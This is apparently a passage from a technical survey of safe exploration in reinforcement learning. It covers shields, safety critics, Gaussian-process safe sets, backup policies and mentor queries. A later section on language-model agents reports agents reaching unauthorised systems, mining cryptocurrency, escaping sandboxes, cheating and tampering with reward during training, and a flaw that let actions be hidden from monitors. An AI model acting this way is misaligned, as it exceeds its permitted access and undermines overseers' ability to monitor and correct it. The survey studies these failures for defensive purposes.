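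The shield's model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions that it learned beforehand from 1,000 episodes. During an episode, it adjusts the weights to fit the latest movements. If the robot is far from any obstacle, the policy acts directly. Otherwise, the policy supplies several candidate actions, and the shield predicts where each would lead. It scores each candidate by subtracting a safety margin from the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle, then picks at random among the highest-scoring candidates that remain safe. If none is safe, it takes the one with the highest score.

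The margin comes from *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to estimate how large the next one might be. Kwon and colleagues set it so that the true error should exceed the estimate at only 2 per cent of steps. They prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is then at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$$

where δ is 0.02 and ε̄ is the share of steps at which the shield finds no safe action. Even if it always finds one, the theorem allows 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. The shield also needs the first 100 steps of each episode to collect errors, and does not apply the margin during that time.

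Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with several algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian. They also added a term to the training objective that discourages actions with high expected costs. The table shows the share of unsafe steps and then the return late in training, averaged over three runs of two million steps. The shield chose from 20 candidate actions.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | With the safety term | With the safety term and shield |
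|---|---|---|---|
| Point, circle | 13.4%, 30.9 | 2.2%, 26.1 | 2.0%, 28.8 |
| Car, circle | 2.6%, 11.5 | 1.7%, 11.4 | 0.9%, 10.3 |
| Point, goal | 3.4%, 18.2 | 2.8%, 17.0 | 2.8%, 17.1 |
| Car, goal | 3.4%, 15.9 | 3.6%, 16.4 | 3.4%, 16.0 |

Unsafe steps on the Point robot's circle task fell by 85 per cent, but nearly all of the reduction came from the safety term. The shield clearly helped only on the car's circle task, and neither addition helped on the car's goal task. Ordinary PPO-Lagrangian was given the hidden physical parameters, while the shielded version had to infer them, so the benefit may be larger than the table shows. Even the best result in the table is about nine unsafe steps per 1,000. Changing the number of candidates had an inconsistent effect, which Kwon and colleagues attribute partly to prediction errors, since these can make the shield rank unsafe actions as safe.

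### A person who blocks catastrophes

People often recognise a catastrophe that they could not describe in a formula. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a learner play Atari games for four hours and block catastrophic actions. A classifier learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over. When the catastrophes were simple, this method prevented all of them without affecting learning. A learner without supervision failed because it forgot about the danger, as the DQN in Lipton and colleagues' experiments did. The classifier prevents this because it keeps what it has learned about danger separate from the policy.

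The classifier needs more examples when a catastrophe is harder to recognise, and rare catastrophes provide few of them. Suppose it needs 1,000 examples of a dangerous action that the learner proposes once in 10,000 steps. A person would have to watch ten million steps, which takes about 280 hours at ten steps per second. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their method would need an infeasible amount of labour in more challenging environments. The policy also keeps changing after the person has left, so it may reach situations unlike any that the person judged, where the classifier has to extrapolate.

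Later designs reduce the human work involved. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a system by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier trained with human help detects unsafe states, and a policy learned from demonstrations then takes over. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), current systems for training physical robots still generally rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these tasks to a second learned agent and keeps the person as a final safeguard. The second agent learns at the same time as the robot, so its early judgements may also be poor.

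### What the policy learns behind a check

Of the checks in this section, only the conservative safety critic and the adaptive shield have results from TRPO- or PPO-style training. ATACOM's experiments used SAC and ProSh's used TD3, both of which reuse stored data. The ProSh paper notes that its shield could also work with PPO.

When a check is combined with PPO, the batch can record either the action the policy proposed or the action the robot took. Suppose the policy proposes running past the stairwell 99 per cent of the time and walking 1 per cent of the time, and the shield always makes the robot walk. If the batch records the proposals, PPO can treat the shield as part of the environment and its formulas remain valid, but PPO then credits running with the safe result of walking. If the batch records what the robot did, every action in it is walking, which breaks the assumption in PPO's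 gradient that the batch is a sample of the policy's own choices. Algorithms that learn from stored data can use such a batch more easily.

Recording the policy's proposed actions can make it depend on the shield. If the shield always blocks running, running never has bad results, so training does not push its probability down, and the robot may run as soon as somebody removes the shield. Designers can keep the shield in place after training. They can also teach the policy itself to be safer. RLIF, a method that *UniIntervene++* describes, gives the learner a negative reward whenever a person intervenes. The safety term in the adaptive shielding experiments has a similar purpose, and the results suggest that it can improve safety more than the shield does.

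A strict check may also block exploration that the robot needs. If the safety critic overestimates the danger of a ramp, the robot may never try the ramp and never collect the data that would correct the estimate. The results with ATACOM and model-based shields show that checks don't always slow learning, since a robot that avoids pointless failures has more time to practise the task. But in those cases the designer had supplied good information about which actions were dangerous. A learned critic has to get that information from failures, demonstrations, a simulator or earlier data. A more cautious critic needs fewer failures to learn from, but it blocks more useful actions.

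The reward can also lead the policy towards the check's mistakes. Suppose a check correctly blocks 99 of 100 dangerous shortcuts. The policy earns nothing extra from those 99, but each time it earns extra reward from the one the check misses, training makes that shortcut more likely. The rate at which dangerous actions get through can therefore rise during training even if the check doesn't change, so the figure of one in 10,000 at the start may be too optimistic later. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" in probabilistic guarantees outside the conditions they assume. They recommend using a shield as one of several safeguards, testing it on rare events and deliberately difficult conditions, and reporting how often it intervenes and when it fails.

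## What must be known in advance

All the checks described so far relied on information about danger from a designer, a supervisor or the robot's own failures. A better algorithm could not remove this dependence, because every learner runs the same risk if nothing distinguishes a fatal action from a harmless one before the robot tries it.

### Two identical doors

Suppose the robot must go through one of two identical doors. One leads to a corridor and the other to an open lift shaft. The shaft is on the left in one possible world and on the right in the other, and the robot can't observe any difference between the two worlds from outside. If its policy picks the left door with probability *p*, it dies with probability *p* in the first world and 1 − *p* in the second. The average over both worlds is

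$$\frac{1}{2}\,p+\frac{1}{2}\,(1-p)=\frac{1}{2}$$

This holds for every *p*, so PPO does no better here than a coin flip. An algorithm that makes the robot more likely to survive in one world makes it less likely to survive in the other. If the robot meets ten independent pairs of doors like this, its chance of surviving them all is 1 in 1,024. It could wait instead of choosing, but that helps only if waiting is known to be safe.

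Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions. Yang and colleagues describe safe exploration as almost impossible if the environment is completely unknown. Every safety guarantee therefore needs prior knowledge or outside help. The prior knowledge can be small. For a robot choosing between doors, knowing what a draught under one of them meant would be enough.

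### Extending a safe area point by point

It helps to know in advance that a small area is safe and that conditions change gradually from place to place. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) relies on both. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from measurements and gives an uncertainty for each estimate, which is small near the measurements and grows further away.

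Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use a similar rule for extending the safe area. A new state *s* counts as safe if there is a state s′ in the current safe area for which

$$l(s')-L\,\|s-s'\|\ge h$$

Here l(s′) is the lowest plausible safety value at s′, and h is the lowest acceptable value. The *Lipschitz constant* L is the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance.

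Suppose the robot needs a floor grip of at least 3 on a scale of 10, and grip changes by at most 1 from one square to the next. At the border of its safe area it measures a grip of 8, give or take 1. The true value is at least 7, so every square up to four steps away has a grip of at least 3. The robot walks four squares, measures 6 and certifies two more. It walks those two and measures 4.5. The true value could be as low as 3.5, so the next square could have a grip of only 2.5, and the robot may not enter it. But if repeated measurements reduce the error to 0.5, the lowest plausible value rises to 4 and the next square becomes safe.

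The robot must also be able to reach a certified square and return from it, as the 2016 method already required. To decide where to measure next, the algorithm of Murali and colleagues keeps a second, optimistic set of states that might still prove safe. It considers the certified states from which one action leads to a state in this set, and sends the robot to the one whose safety value is most uncertain.

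Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues applied the Gaussian-process approach to continuous motion in 2017. According to Yang and colleagues, their method improves a model of the system and a control policy together, and uses a *Lyapunov function*, a mathematical test of stability, to determine how far the safe region extends. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out that the method relies on manually resetting the system at every time step.

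Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulate, because computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take a thousand times as much computation. Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. They store a few running totals for each state, and a new measurement changes only the totals of its neighbours. Each update therefore takes about the same time.

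Under their theorem, the robot has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never entering an unsafe state during the run. This is much stronger than a limit on average cost because it applies to every state the robot visits. In the experiments δ was 0.05, so the theorem would allow up to one run in 20 to include a violation. The theorem also assumes that L and the exact result of each action are known in advance, and that only the rewards and safety values are unknown.

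On a randomly generated grid of 20 by 20 squares, neither the new method nor an earlier Gaussian-process method entered an unsafe state. Both found similar rewards, but the new method needed more steps and much less computing time. On a 40-by-40 map of Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe, the new method explored without a violation in 0.79 seconds of computing time, while the Gaussian-process method had one violation and took 10.73 seconds. Murali and colleagues report that their method certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for the Gaussian-process method. The claim of nearly three times as many safe states is doubtful because the map has only 1,600 squares, a sixth of them unsafe.

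### Optimism about reward, pessimism about danger

A robot that assumes the best about untried actions explores well but ignores danger, while one that assumes the worst about everything hardly explores. Several methods combine the two by being optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. Suppose the robot has the following estimates for three routes, and its limit is 0.02 falls per crossing:

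| Route | Plausible return | Plausible falls per crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 4.3 | 0 |
| Ramp | 3.0 to 6.0 | 0 to 0.01 |
| Edge | 4.5 to 7.0 | 0 to 0.20 |

With optimism alone, the robot would choose the edge, and with pessimism alone it would choose the wall and never learn the ramp's return. Under the combined rule, it first rules out the edge, because the worst plausible fall rate there is above the limit, and then chooses the ramp for its best plausible return. If the ramp turns out to return only 3.5, the robot has lost a few points and can go back to the wall. It can't undo a fatal fall, so the rule uses the worst plausible value for fall rate and the best plausible value for return.

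Walking on the ramp may also show the robot how well its feet grip. This could lower the worst plausible fall rate on the edge to 0.01, which would make the edge available. But if the ramp's best plausible return were only 4.0, a robot that pursued reward would stay by the wall and never learn this.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, therefore ignore reward at first. Their algorithm learns a model that predicts the next state, along with an uncertainty σ for each prediction, and keeps the set F of all models that fit the data. During the first phase it looks for the policy that

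$$\text{maximises}\quad \max_{f\in F}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\left(\sum_t\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\right)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f\in F}\,\eta_C(\pi,f)\le d$$

The robot seeks out the situations it predicts least well, but uses only policies whose expected cost is within the limit even under the worst plausible model. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies meet this constraint. In the second phase, ActSafe maximises reward under the same constraint.

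The theorem for the idealised version of ActSafe guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every policy the robot runs has an expected cost within the limit. It also guarantees that, after enough episodes, ActSafe finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by expanding safely from its starting point. The theorem assumes that the designer supplies at least one safe policy, that the system responds smoothly to actions, and that the random disturbances follow a bell curve. The number of episodes that is enough grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so making episodes ten times as long raises this worst-case figure at least a millionfold.

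As and colleagues tested a version with a Gaussian process on a pendulum and on cart-pole, with ten episodes of exploration each. It incurred no safety costs, while a version without pessimism and an earlier exploration algorithm that ignores safety both incurred some. However, it earned a somewhat lower reward on the task that followed.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses a group of neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. The theorem does not cover this version. Networks with random initial weights cannot predict danger, so the robot first collects data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues compare this to practice under supervision. This period supplies less than 5 per cent of the data, but it is when a physical robot would be most likely to damage something. Afterwards, ActSafe violated the limit far less than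 CPO and two other methods that use learned models, and it earned slightly less reward than the better of those two. On three navigation tasks with rare rewards, it did much better than a version that pursued reward from the start, and exceeded the limit only once.

### A backup policy that takes over

Wendl and colleagues start from a single cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, uses this backup policy whenever a new action might be too costly. At each step it calculates

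$$\Phi=\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,Q_C(s_t,a_t)$$

The sum is the cost so far in the episode. Q_C is a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the robot took the proposed action once and then left control to the backup policy. The robot takes the action if Φ is below the limit, and otherwise the backup policy acts. Suppose the limit is 10, the robot has incurred a cost of 4, and the estimate for the proposed action is 5. Ignoring discounting, Φ is 9 and the robot takes the action. If it had incurred a cost of 6, Φ would be 11 and the backup policy would take over.

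The estimate is pessimistic because SOOPER adds the model's uncertainty, multiplied by a weight, to the cost of every step. The theorem requires a weight of about 5,900 when γ is 0.99, there are four state variables, costs are at most 1, random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1 and error bars are two standard deviations. An uncertainty of 0.00005 at every step would then add about 30 to the estimated cost, more than the usual benchmark limit of 25. Wendl and colleagues tried several weights on a task in which a cart swings up a pole. With higher weights, the cost stayed reliably within the limit but the agent earned less reward.

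SOOPER trains the new policy inside its learned model, where mistakes are harmless. Whenever the backup policy would take over, the simulated episode ends and the new policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup policy would have collected from then on. The new policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the backup policy when it can collect more reward itself. A bonus for uncertainty encourages exploration, so unlike ActSafe, SOOPER needs no separate phase without reward.

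One theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Another bounds the *cumulative regret*, the total return the robot loses by not starting with the best safe policy. Apart from a factor that depends on how hard the system is to model, this bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so after 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the average loss per episode would be a tenth as large. ActSafe's theorem doesn't bound regret, so its policies could perform very badly during exploration.

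Wendl and colleagues also trained backup policies in simulators that differed from the test environment, such as in friction or pole length. SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit on every task and did at least as well as any competing method that stayed within it. They then ran it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. In five training runs, the reward roughly doubled and the average cost stayed within the limit. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's speed, so the car could touch a tyre gently and still stay within the limit.

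The backup policy also helps the robot learn. In one experiment, the robot had to find a goal half the original size. It learned the task within 200 episodes when it started from a policy trained on the larger goal, but not when it started from scratch. A simple backup policy that only braked also kept the cost within the limit, but the robot learned more slowly.

### What zero violation means

Some theoretical papers promise "zero constraint violation" during learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for tasks with several objectives, such as speed and energy use, and a finite number of states and actions. The proof assumes that the learner is given a *strictly safe* policy, whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, along with that expected cost. For a car, the policy might be a set of cautious driving rules with a low speed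 limit.

The gap between the policy's cost and the limit leaves room to explore. Suppose the limit is 1, the known policy has an expected cost of 0.4, and an untested policy could cost up to 10. The robot can choose the untested policy at random in 6.25 per cent of episodes, because 0.9375 × 0.4 + 0.0625 × 10 = 1. If the known policy already had a cost of 1, the robot could not try the untested policy without risking a violation.

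"Zero violation" therefore refers to each policy's average cost, not to individual episodes. Li and colleagues also cover limits for single time steps, but these too apply to the expected cost.

The algorithm combines optimistic reward estimates with pessimistic cost estimates. With high probability, every policy it runs meets the constraints, and the final policy's distance from the optimum shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. Li and colleagues then weaken the assumptions. If the learner knows a strictly safe policy but not its cost, it can estimate the cost cautiously and still avoid violations. If it knows neither, it must first search for a safe policy, so the guarantee against violations no longer covers the beginning of training. The theorem then allows a fixed total amount of violation, which doesn't grow with further training.

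### Asking a mentor

A robot facing two identical doors could also ask someone who knows the building. Plaut and colleagues study how often it would have to ask. At each step, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these probabilities, but its aim is to maximise their product over all T steps. Most learning theory uses the sum of losses instead, which can hide how quickly small risks of a fatal mistake accumulate.

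Asking the mentor is useful only if the answers also apply to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this condition *local generalisation*. Under it, an agent in one situation can copy the mentor's action from another. Its probability of avoiding catastrophe then differs from what it would be with the mentor's action for the current situation by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant.

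Even this is not enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls to zero as T grows, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. The right action in each section is independent of the others, and L is 1. A wrong action never carries more than a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe. But an agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least nine sections out of ten. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

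The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods when mistakes are harmless. The algorithm keeps a collection of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that agree with the mentor. It queries the mentor at random on some steps, and always does so when the current situation is too far from every past situation in which the mentor chose the proposed action. As the number of steps T grows, the share of steps with queries and the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor both approach zero.

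How fast they fall depends on the number of measurements that describe a situation. The table applies the theorem's growth rates to a million steps. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so the figures show only the trend.

| Measurements per situation | Share of steps with a question | Extra risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |

A walking robot has dozens of joint angles and speeds, so the bound has little practical use unless a few measurements capture everything relevant to safety. The result is also purely theoretical, and it assumes that the mentor can always answer before the robot has to act. Like the mentor-guided agent of Cohen and colleagues, this agent is only as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues left open whether a similar algorithm exists for an agent that must also earn reward in a single unbroken run with irreversible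 actions.

### When the assumptions are wrong

SOOPER deliberately takes the robot into states that its backup policy would have avoided, so the backup policy may have to take over in unfamiliar ones. The safety theorem therefore assumes that the backup policy's expected cost is low enough in every state, not only at the start of an episode. Suppose instead that the backup policy was trained on dry floors and falls in one out of 50 takeovers on polished tiles, while the model predicts one in 1,000. With one takeover per episode, 1,000 episodes would include about 20 falls instead of one. The falls would improve the model and make SOOPER hand over earlier, but an earlier handover doesn't help if the backup policy is what fails.

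Pessimism has a similar limit, because it guards against the worst *plausible* model and offers no protection if the true system is not among the plausible ones. The theorems assume that this is unlikely. In practice, ActSafe and SOOPER measure uncertainty by the disagreement between several networks trained on the same data. If those data include no wet floors, every network may predict normal braking on a wet floor, and the measured uncertainty will be low even though the prediction is wrong.

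Wendl and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the actions, up to an eighth of their full range in either direction. The average cost stayed within the limit on every task. This is good evidence that SOOPER tolerates noise its theorem does not cover, provided the backup policy is cautious enough, but weaker evidence about a hazard that is missing from the model.

The smoothness assumption can be wrong in the same way. Suppose grip can change by 2 per square near a wet patch, but the designer assumed 1. From a square where the lowest plausible grip is 7, the robot will still certify a square four steps away, where the true grip could be zero. It can't rule this out with measurements from inside its safe area. The designer could assume 2 everywhere, but the robot could then use the same measurement to certify squares only up to two steps away. Yang and colleagues prove that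 the safe zone can't grow without some assumption of continuity, because the robot would otherwise learn nothing about the outside from data collected inside.

Floor height violates the smoothness assumption at a staircase because it drops suddenly at the edge. But the distance to the edge changes by at most one metre for every metre the robot moves, so a robot that can sense the edge can use this distance as a safety measure that satisfies the assumption. Much of the prior knowledge in these methods consists of choices like this one.

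### How far these methods scale

The methods with the strongest guarantees handle much smaller problems than PPO. The legged-robot training run described earlier used 590 million transitions. Fitting a standard Gaussian process to that many measurements would take about 10¹⁷ times as much computation as fitting one to 1,000. The method of Murali and colleagues avoids this growth in computation but requires a finite list of states. Two variables with 20 values each give 400 states, but 30 such variables would give about 10³⁹. The theorem by Li and colleagues also requires a finite number of states and actions.

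The neural-network versions of ActSafe and SOOPER have both learned from camera images, and SOOPER has also learned to make a simulated humanoid walk without exceeding its joint limits. But the theorems do not fully cover these versions, because nobody has shown that the networks' uncertainty estimates are always large enough. Neither was compared with PPO. Both methods also depend on resets between episodes, and Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run without resets as an unsolved problem.

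These methods usually need far less real experience than PPO because they store their data and train inside a learned model. PPO could be part of such a system. SOOPER's training inside the model has no safety constraint, so a standard algorithm can do it, although the experiments used an actor-critic method that reuses stored data. PPO could train there for millions of steps, with the simulated robot free to fall, while the physical robot ran only the resulting policy, with the backup policy ready to take over. The trust region would then affect how well PPO learned, but the robot's safety would depend on the model and the backup policy.

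## Training language-model agents that can act on real systems

A robot that learns in simulation can fall without harming anything. Language-model agents similarly train in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment where they can edit files, run programs and use other tools. But the programs run on real computers, which may be able to reach others. The agent's exploration during training can therefore affect systems unrelated to its task.

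### Unrequested actions during training

The clearest published case is in *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes how Alibaba trained ROME, a model that uses tools to complete programming tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack, but the violations recurred over several runs. When they compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs, they found that the violations matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one case, the agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. It also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The tasks did not request or require these actions.

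The training curves had not revealed the problem, partly because an episode earned a positive reward only if the agent's work passed all the tests. Suppose the agent mines in 1 per cent of episodes and solves half of its tasks whether it mines or not. Mining then has an advantage of zero, so the reward curve looks normal and training does not tend to make mining rarer.

The developers call the actions side effects of tool use under reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but they don't compare ROME's behaviour with that of the same model before reinforcement learning in their account, so it is unclear how much that stage contributed. The incidents are also not evidence against PPO, because ROME's training algorithm builds on REINFORCE, which the developers preferred to PPO-style methods. The algorithm treats all the text leading up to a tool call as a single action. In response to the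 incidents, the developers created tasks with hidden security traps, and examples of how to complete them safely, for later training.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes, and it fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The models now use stored copies of web pages and simulated websites instead.

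In the best-known incident of that year, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened in July during an evaluation, which tests a model without updating it, but it still affected training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment, which gave the company time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring.

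In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations in an outside organisation's environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

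The same post contains stronger evidence about training. Anthropic suspects that its incidents were partly caused by environments in which a model could earn reward by cheating, or could succeed only by cheating. In February it had undone three days of training after seeing signs of such cheating. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use because of cheating, broken tasks or configuration errors.

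To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the same model misbehaved less. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model more dangerous in other situations. However, Anthropic chose the environments because they were flawed, and another language model simulated the results of every tool call, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect.

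These cases show that a model can do harm while it explores. Neither company names the training algorithm in its account, so the cases don't show that PPO caused the harm or that a better trust region would have prevented it.

### Which failure each safeguard addresses

Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That definition concerns the finished system, but OpenAI's proposal also covers the policies that run during training, as safe exploration requires. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a long-term aim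 and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

*Alignment training* is meant to make the policy propose fewer harmful actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines advise developers to clean up tasks that reward cheating and to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. But a model still in training may not yet have learned to behave well. OpenAI therefore relies more on isolation and monitoring at this stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

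*Isolation* limits what a harmful action can affect by blocking whole routes to the outside, so unlike a shield, it doesn't need to recognise which actions are harmful. It fails if someone leaves a route open by mistake, as happened in September, so OpenAI now uses several barriers. Isolation can also inconvenience researchers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to move into them, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

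*Monitoring* is for harmful actions that the other safeguards fail to prevent. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and otherwise were expected to pause the activity. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but someone or something must first give it. Anthropic's monitor for its own evaluations works more like a shield, because it blocks flagged actions before they run. The company uses a similar monitor in training, modified so that the model does not learn to evade it.

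Monitoring also takes computing power and staff time. OpenAI estimated that it uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. False alarms can take up much of the staff time. Suppose that one episode in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches every harmful episode but also flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million episodes it raises 10 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so staff may start to dismiss alarms too easily. Anthropic found that reviewers checking its training environments had wrongly dismissed some flags.

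A monitor may also miss activity altogether. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes as of their October report.

*Conditions for continuing a run* are meant to stop managers from keeping an expensive run going despite warnings. Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review the safety case and each can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. These conditions depend on the company enforcing its own rules. OpenAI later proposed common standards under which developers would prove that their safeguards were adequate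 before a model passed a set capability limit. The proposal left open how those limits would be enforced, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Why a KL penalty does not bound rare harm

Another restraint is the KL penalty that often keeps a language model close to its original version. With this penalty, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi(R)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{original}})$$

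where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. As with the KL limits on single updates, a rare action can become much more common at little cost. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the approximate divergence from raising an action's probability from *q* to a much larger, but still small, value α:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\alpha\,\ln\frac{\alpha}{q}$$

Suppose the original model causes harm in one episode out of a million. The table gives the exact divergence if training makes harmful episodes more common and changes nothing else.

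| Harmful episodes per million | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 |

If the model uses two equivalent phrases equally often and training changes the split to 60:40, the divergence is 0.02. This harmless change produces more than three times as much divergence as making harm a thousand times more common.

The KL penalty is weakest where cheating is the only way to succeed. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each episode's original probability by exp(R/β), where R is the episode's reward and β is the penalty's weight, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose that honest attempts at a task always fail and earn 0, while a harmful shortcut earns 1. With β at 0.1, the shortcut's probability rises from one in a million to about one in 46. With β at 0.05, it rises to 99.8 per cent.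 Removing the flawed task would be much more reliable than tuning β.

The main theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* covers rewards with no upper limit. Suppose a policy raises the probability of a reward above some large value *t* to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the average reward. If the original probability falls like 1/t², which makes the rewards heavy-tailed, the divergence from the original policy is 0.08 when *t* is 1,000 and only 0.00015 when *t* is a million. If the original probability falls like e⁻ᵗ, the divergence stays near 10. With heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence. The theorem is about rewards that bring no real benefit, but for an agent with tools, the rare high-reward episodes could be harmful.

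The theorem does not apply to every training run. The two reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light tails. The paper proves that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, optimising with a KL penalty can produce large gains in usefulness. A bounded reward also prevents the effect, and the pass-or-fail rewards common in agent training are bounded. However, the shortcut example also used a bounded reward, so bounding the reward does not keep harmful actions rare.

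### Provably safe exploration from human feedback

In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) aim to keep every policy run during training within set limits on harm. Their method learns from people who compare responses and judge whether each one is acceptable. It also runs slightly altered versions of the current policy to find out how to improve it, and the limits apply to those versions too.

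The method first estimates how far the policy is from each limit, then subtracts an allowance for error. If the estimated margin is 0.4 and the allowance is 0.1, the method uses a margin of 0.3, and the next update may use at most half of that, or 0.15. A barrier like the one in LBPO also pushes the policy away from the limits as the margins shrink. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy during training stays within the limits.

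The theorem assumes that the developer already has a policy that meets every limit with some margin. It also requires known bounds on how quickly the policy changes with its parameters, and a known formula that relates people's judgements to actual harm. Near any limit, some small change to the policy must increase every margin that is running out. For agents with tools, the safe starting policy may be the hardest of these to obtain, since OpenAI cannot yet fully trust a model in training and relies on isolation for that reason. The limits also apply to expected harm, so a policy can meet them and still cause a rare catastrophe.

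Chen and colleagues tested their method on a language model with 3 billion parameters, but trained only eight parameters in a small added component. In three runs of 300 updates, none of their policies exceeded the limit on estimated harm, compared with 43.5 per cent of the policies from a method with an adjustable penalty. Their method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the adjustable-penalty method reached 2.94. These results support the theorem, but the test favoured it because a program simulated the human judgements using the formula that the theorem assumes.

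Real people could not easily replace that program, because a full run at these settings, with one limit on harm, uses about 157 million judgements. Part of the theorem's requirement also grows with the fifth power of the number of trained parameters, so training 80 parameters instead of eight would multiply that part by 100,000.

The method also needs people to judge a response after the model has produced it. This can work for text that nobody has acted on yet, but an agent's command may already have done damage by the time anyone judges it.
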